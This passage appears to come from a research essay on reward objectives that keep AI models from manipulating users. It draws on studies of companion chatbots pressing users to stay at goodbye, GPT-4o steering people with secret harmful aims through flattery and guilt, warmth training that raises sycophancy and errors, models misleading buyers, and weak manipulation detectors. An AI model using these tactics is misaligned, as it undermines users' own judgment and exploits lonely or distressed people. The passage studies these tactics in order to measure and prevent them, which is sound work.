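In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply made participants more curious but didn't change their enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. In a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. A reward for longer conversations would favour all five tactics.

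Some delays in ending a conversation are justified. If a user in distress says goodnight, the assistant may ask whether they are safe before they go. A rule against anything that prolongs a conversation after a goodbye would penalise this question as well as pleas to stay. The rule would also miss attachment that forms without any attempt to delay the user's exit. Participants in the month-long trial of relationship-seeking models could stop whenever they liked, and many were still sad to lose the model.

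### Disclosure and hidden aims

The "one more thing" reply kept people in the conversation longest, yet those who read it were no more inclined to leave the app than those who read a neutral goodbye. People rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply when the researchers asked directly, but De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. A developer who waits for complaints or cancellations will therefore miss the most effective tactic in the table.

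Disclosure should help. According to a 2026 summary of the research by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive a manipulative intent. Someone who knows that the companion promises "one more thing" at every goodbye has little reason to wait for it.

The disclosure has to describe the tactic. Many proposed laws would only require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users already know this and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

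Some manipulation works even when it is fully disclosed. People readily recognised the companion that grabs the user's arm as manipulative, but it still kept them chatting about four times as long as the neutral reply did. Some wrote more because they were angry, and others replied out of politeness. People can have both motives even when they know what the companion is doing, so a developer who relied on disclosure alone as the test would wrongly class the tactic as benign.

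Disclosure also matters when the assistant steers people towards something good. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In two of the six groups, the model had a secret harmful aim, such as making a lonely user dependent on AI. In two others it had a secret prosocial aim, and in the last two it gave balanced advice. Within each pair, only one group's model used the participant's personal profile. For both kinds of secret aim, the model had a list of tactics such as flattery, guilt and appeals to authority, and the same instructions for steering the user.

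Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those whose model had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. The aim therefore affected people even though the permitted tactics were the same, and a penalty on the tactics alone couldn't have distinguished the two kinds of conversation.

Shen and colleagues also scored every conversation with prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. A developer therefore can't treat a low detector score as evidence that users were unaffected. The detectors may still be good at recognising tactics, which is what they were built to do, since a tactic can fail and a large change of belief can be the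 correction of a mistake.

Four language models did better when asked to predict each participant's final rating, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Their predictions were still wrong by 14 to 17 points on average, while beliefs had moved by only about 16 points. A developer therefore needs real users for step 3 of the matched test.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* separates harm in the outcome from harm in the process, and holds that manipulation always involves the second kind because it undermines the person's own deliberation. On this view, a secret push towards healthy habits is harmful even if the person benefits from the habits. There is also a practical reason not to train an assistant this way. An assistant rewarded for secretly steering people towards good ends becomes better at steering them, and it could use that skill for bad ends too.

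### Why a penalty on warmth fails

Making the assistant less warm is simpler than asking the four questions, but it can't make the warm, informative reply score highest in the three-reply case. Suppose the developer subtracts k from the total rating of every warm reply. The warm, informative reply then scores 1.60 − k and the flattering one 1.86 − k, so the flattering reply stays 0.26 ahead for any k. Once k exceeds 0.46, the plain reply scores highest, at 1.40.

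A penalty that grows with warmth could work in principle, but only if the warm, informative reply seems less than half as warm as the flattering one. Suppose the flattering reply loses k and the informative reply loses wk, where w is its warmth as a fraction of the flattering reply's. The informative reply beats the flattering one if k(1 − w) is more than 0.26, and it beats the plain one if wk is less than 0.20. Both can be true only if w is below about 0.43. In the matched dialogues, the informative and flattering replies are equally warm, so w is 1.

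The best argument for such a penalty is that warm models make more mistakes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the result, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, and tested them on questions with known answers:

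| Test | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The warm models had higher error rates than the originals, and the gap varied with what users wrote alongside their questions. It averaged 7.4 percentage points on plain questions, 11.9 when users also expressed sadness, and 11 when they stated a wrong belief.

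Training as such did not cause the problem. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. Standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics would not have revealed the problem, because four of the five warm models scored about as well as the originals.

These results don't show that friendliness itself causes errors. The warm rewrites combined empathy and an informal tone with validating language, so the models may have learned to agree with users as well as to be kind. Instructing the models to be warm, without training them to be, had smaller and less consistent effects.

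Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether a model can be both warm and accurate. They suggest rewarding the two together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also makes models easier to talk into harmful output, and tried a similar remedy. They rewrote the users in their training data to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, so that the examples showed kindness without agreement. They present this as a safer way to train four models for warmth. Because they studied safety, someone would still have to test whether the same data preserve accuracy with sad or mistaken users. Their work suggests that a developer should try changing the examples before giving up warmth.

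### When most flags are false

A developer could instead train a detector for cultivation and penalise only the conversations it flags. Suppose 2% of conversations involve cultivation, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the benign ones. Among 10,000 conversations it flags

- 0.90 × 200 = 180 that involve cultivation
- 0.05 × 9,800 = 490 that are benign.

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. Nearly three-quarters of the penalties fall on benign talk.

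The effect on training depends on which benign conversations the detector flags. If the false alarms are random, the penalty lowers the score of every benign reply by 5% of its full value on average, and that of flattery by 90%. In the three-reply case, the warm reply then scores highest once the full penalty exceeds 0.31.

The false alarms are unlikely to be random, however, because benign rapport looks more like cultivation than plain talk does. Suppose that a tenth of the benign conversations are warm and that all the false alarms fall on them. An overall false alarm rate of 5% then means that the detector flags half of the warm conversations. The warm reply now needs a penalty above 0.65 to beat flattery, but any penalty above 0.40 puts it behind the plain reply, so no penalty makes it score highest. Above 0.51 the plain reply scores highest, as it did with the blanket penalty on warmth.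 The developer should therefore measure false alarms on warm, benign conversations separately.

There is little evidence on such detectors. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a small test of a detector for *parasocial* relationships, which are one-sided attachments. Claude wrote 30 conversations. Ten were parasocial, ten had a sycophantic chatbot but no such attachment, and ten had neither. Another Claude model read each conversation one message at a time and judged it five times at every step.

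| Votes needed for a flag | Parasocial | Sycophantic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The unanimous rule made no mistakes, but 20 benign conversations are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A rule with a 14% false-alarm rate would still produce no false alarms in 20 conversations about 5% of the time. If 2% of conversations involved cultivation, only about 13% of the flags from a detector with that rate would be correct, even if it caught every case. Since Claude models wrote and judged the conversations, the examples may also have been easier to classify than real ones.

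In four of the ten parasocial conversations, the detector flagged a message from the user. One user began by saying the chatbot was the only source they still trusted. Such a flag is useful for offering help but works poorly as a training penalty. If training compares several replies to the same message, all of them lose the same amount and the penalty has no effect. If it compares different conversations, the assistant can raise its score by driving lonely users away.

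### Scoring single replies

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) more broadly tests whether assistants support people's ability to shape their own future. It covers six behaviours, with 500 simulated user messages for each. OpenAI's o3 model scored the replies by deducting points from ten. The table shows the average scores for 25 models released up to August 2025.

| Behaviour | Average score |
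|---|---|
| Respecting the user's unusual values | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

The researchers also had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. o3's scores agreed with the average human score at 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. So o3 matches the average human score at least as well as one person does, but reasonable people differ a great deal about what supports a user.

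In the test of social boundaries, the simulated user asks the assistant to take on a relationship, such as best friend or mentor. A model loses points if it accepts or doesn't mention the dangers of emotional dependence. Three Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94%, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. This large difference doesn't show whether the later models cultivate trust, because a model could decline to be a user's best friend and still flatter them at length, or agree to be a mentor and give honest advice about when to look elsewhere. Each test also consists of one message and one reply, so it can't measure how a user's trust changes over time.

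Instructions also affect the scores. Sturgeon and colleagues later ran 600 of the tests on nine models from 2026, once with an instruction to support the user's autonomy and once with an instruction to follow requests directly. Every model scored higher with the first instruction, by 6.5 to 21 points. The difference was largest for leaving important decisions to the user, where it averaged 30 points. A developer should therefore test an assistant with the same instructions it will have when deployed. The researchers also warn against using the scores as training targets.

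A good result in one kind of task also doesn't show that a model will do well in others. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks, including bargaining, debating and selling. They ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one task barely predicted its rank in another. The model that manipulated most in debating manipulated least in selling. Each correlation is rough because it is based on only six models, but the results show no sign of a general tendency to manipulate that one test could measure.

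In the same experiments, how much a model misled buyers depended mainly on the product, since an honest seller of a defective one will lose the sale. An assistant tested only where honesty has no downside may look better than it is. The matched dialogues should therefore include cases where admitting a weakness is likely to lower the user's rating.

### Measuring lost helpfulness

An objective can pass all these tests by making the assistant less useful. To find out, the developer can randomly assign users to the current assistant, to one trained on the new objective, or to a plain one. Different uses need different measures:

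| Use | What to measure | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Results on a test taken later without the assistant | Learners who give up when they get hints instead of answers |
| Emotional support | Well-being and loneliness after several weeks, and whether users felt understood | Isolated users who stop confiding or leave |
| Factual advice | Value lost through misplaced reliance, and time spent | Users who start checking answers they could have followed |

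Evaluating a tutor requires testing learners later as well as examining the tutor's replies. *HumanAgencyBench* deducts seven of ten points for giving the answer to a learner who asked for guidance, so an assistant can score well by withholding answers even if the learner understands no more than before. The developer has to include learners who dropped out in the later test, because otherwise a tutor that discouraged the weakest ones would appear to teach better.

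Emotional support can comfort people without improving their health. In the month-long trial, relationship-seeking models made people feel more understood but not measurably healthier. If a new objective removes that gain, developers will find no loss if they measure only health and a large loss if they measure only comfort. The report on the trial should include both results, because feeling less understood is a loss to users even if their health doesn't change.

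To test factual advice, the developer should ask the model each question three times: neutrally, with an expression of sadness, and with a wrong belief attached. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a model can do well on the first version and much worse on the other two.

The developer shouldn't average the results across the three uses. Suppose factual advice makes up 85% of conversations and improves by 0.05, emotional support makes up 5% and gets worse by 0.30, and tutoring makes up the remaining 10% and stays the same. The average improves by 0.0275, even though the people who wanted support are much worse off.

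### Results that should stop a release

The developer should write down the limits before seeing any results, because a popular assistant creates pressure to explain bad ones away. Four findings should stop a release:

- **The objective prefers cultivation.** It scores the cultivation version above the rapport version more often than not, overall or for any group of users the developer sampled separately.
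- **Users follow more bad advice.** They rely on unsure answers more often than with the current assistant, or their reliance no longer falls when a class of answers gets worse.
- **The assistant holds people back at goodbye.** Genuine safety checks are the exception.
- **One use gets clearly worse.** Tutoring, emotional support or factual advice falls by more than the agreed margin, whatever happens to the average.

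Flourish shows that an assistant can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but 200 goodbyes without such pressure only rule out a rate above about 1.5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 goodbyes without a single case. Even that rate would affect thousands of people if the assistant had millions of conversations a day.

A rise in detector flags or a lower score on *HumanAgencyBench* is a reason to read the conversations, but is not enough on its own to stop a release, because either could mean that the assistant has become kinder.

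An objective that favours the plain reply is harder to judge, since it fails the matched test without manipulating anyone. Whether to release an assistant trained on it should depend on the assistant it would replace. If the current assistant flatters its users, switching to the plain reply raises the real value of the second turn from 0.42 to 0.50, and the developer should release the new assistant while working on something better. If the current assistant gives the warm, informative reply, the switch would lower that value from 0.70 to 0.50, and the developer should keep the current assistant.
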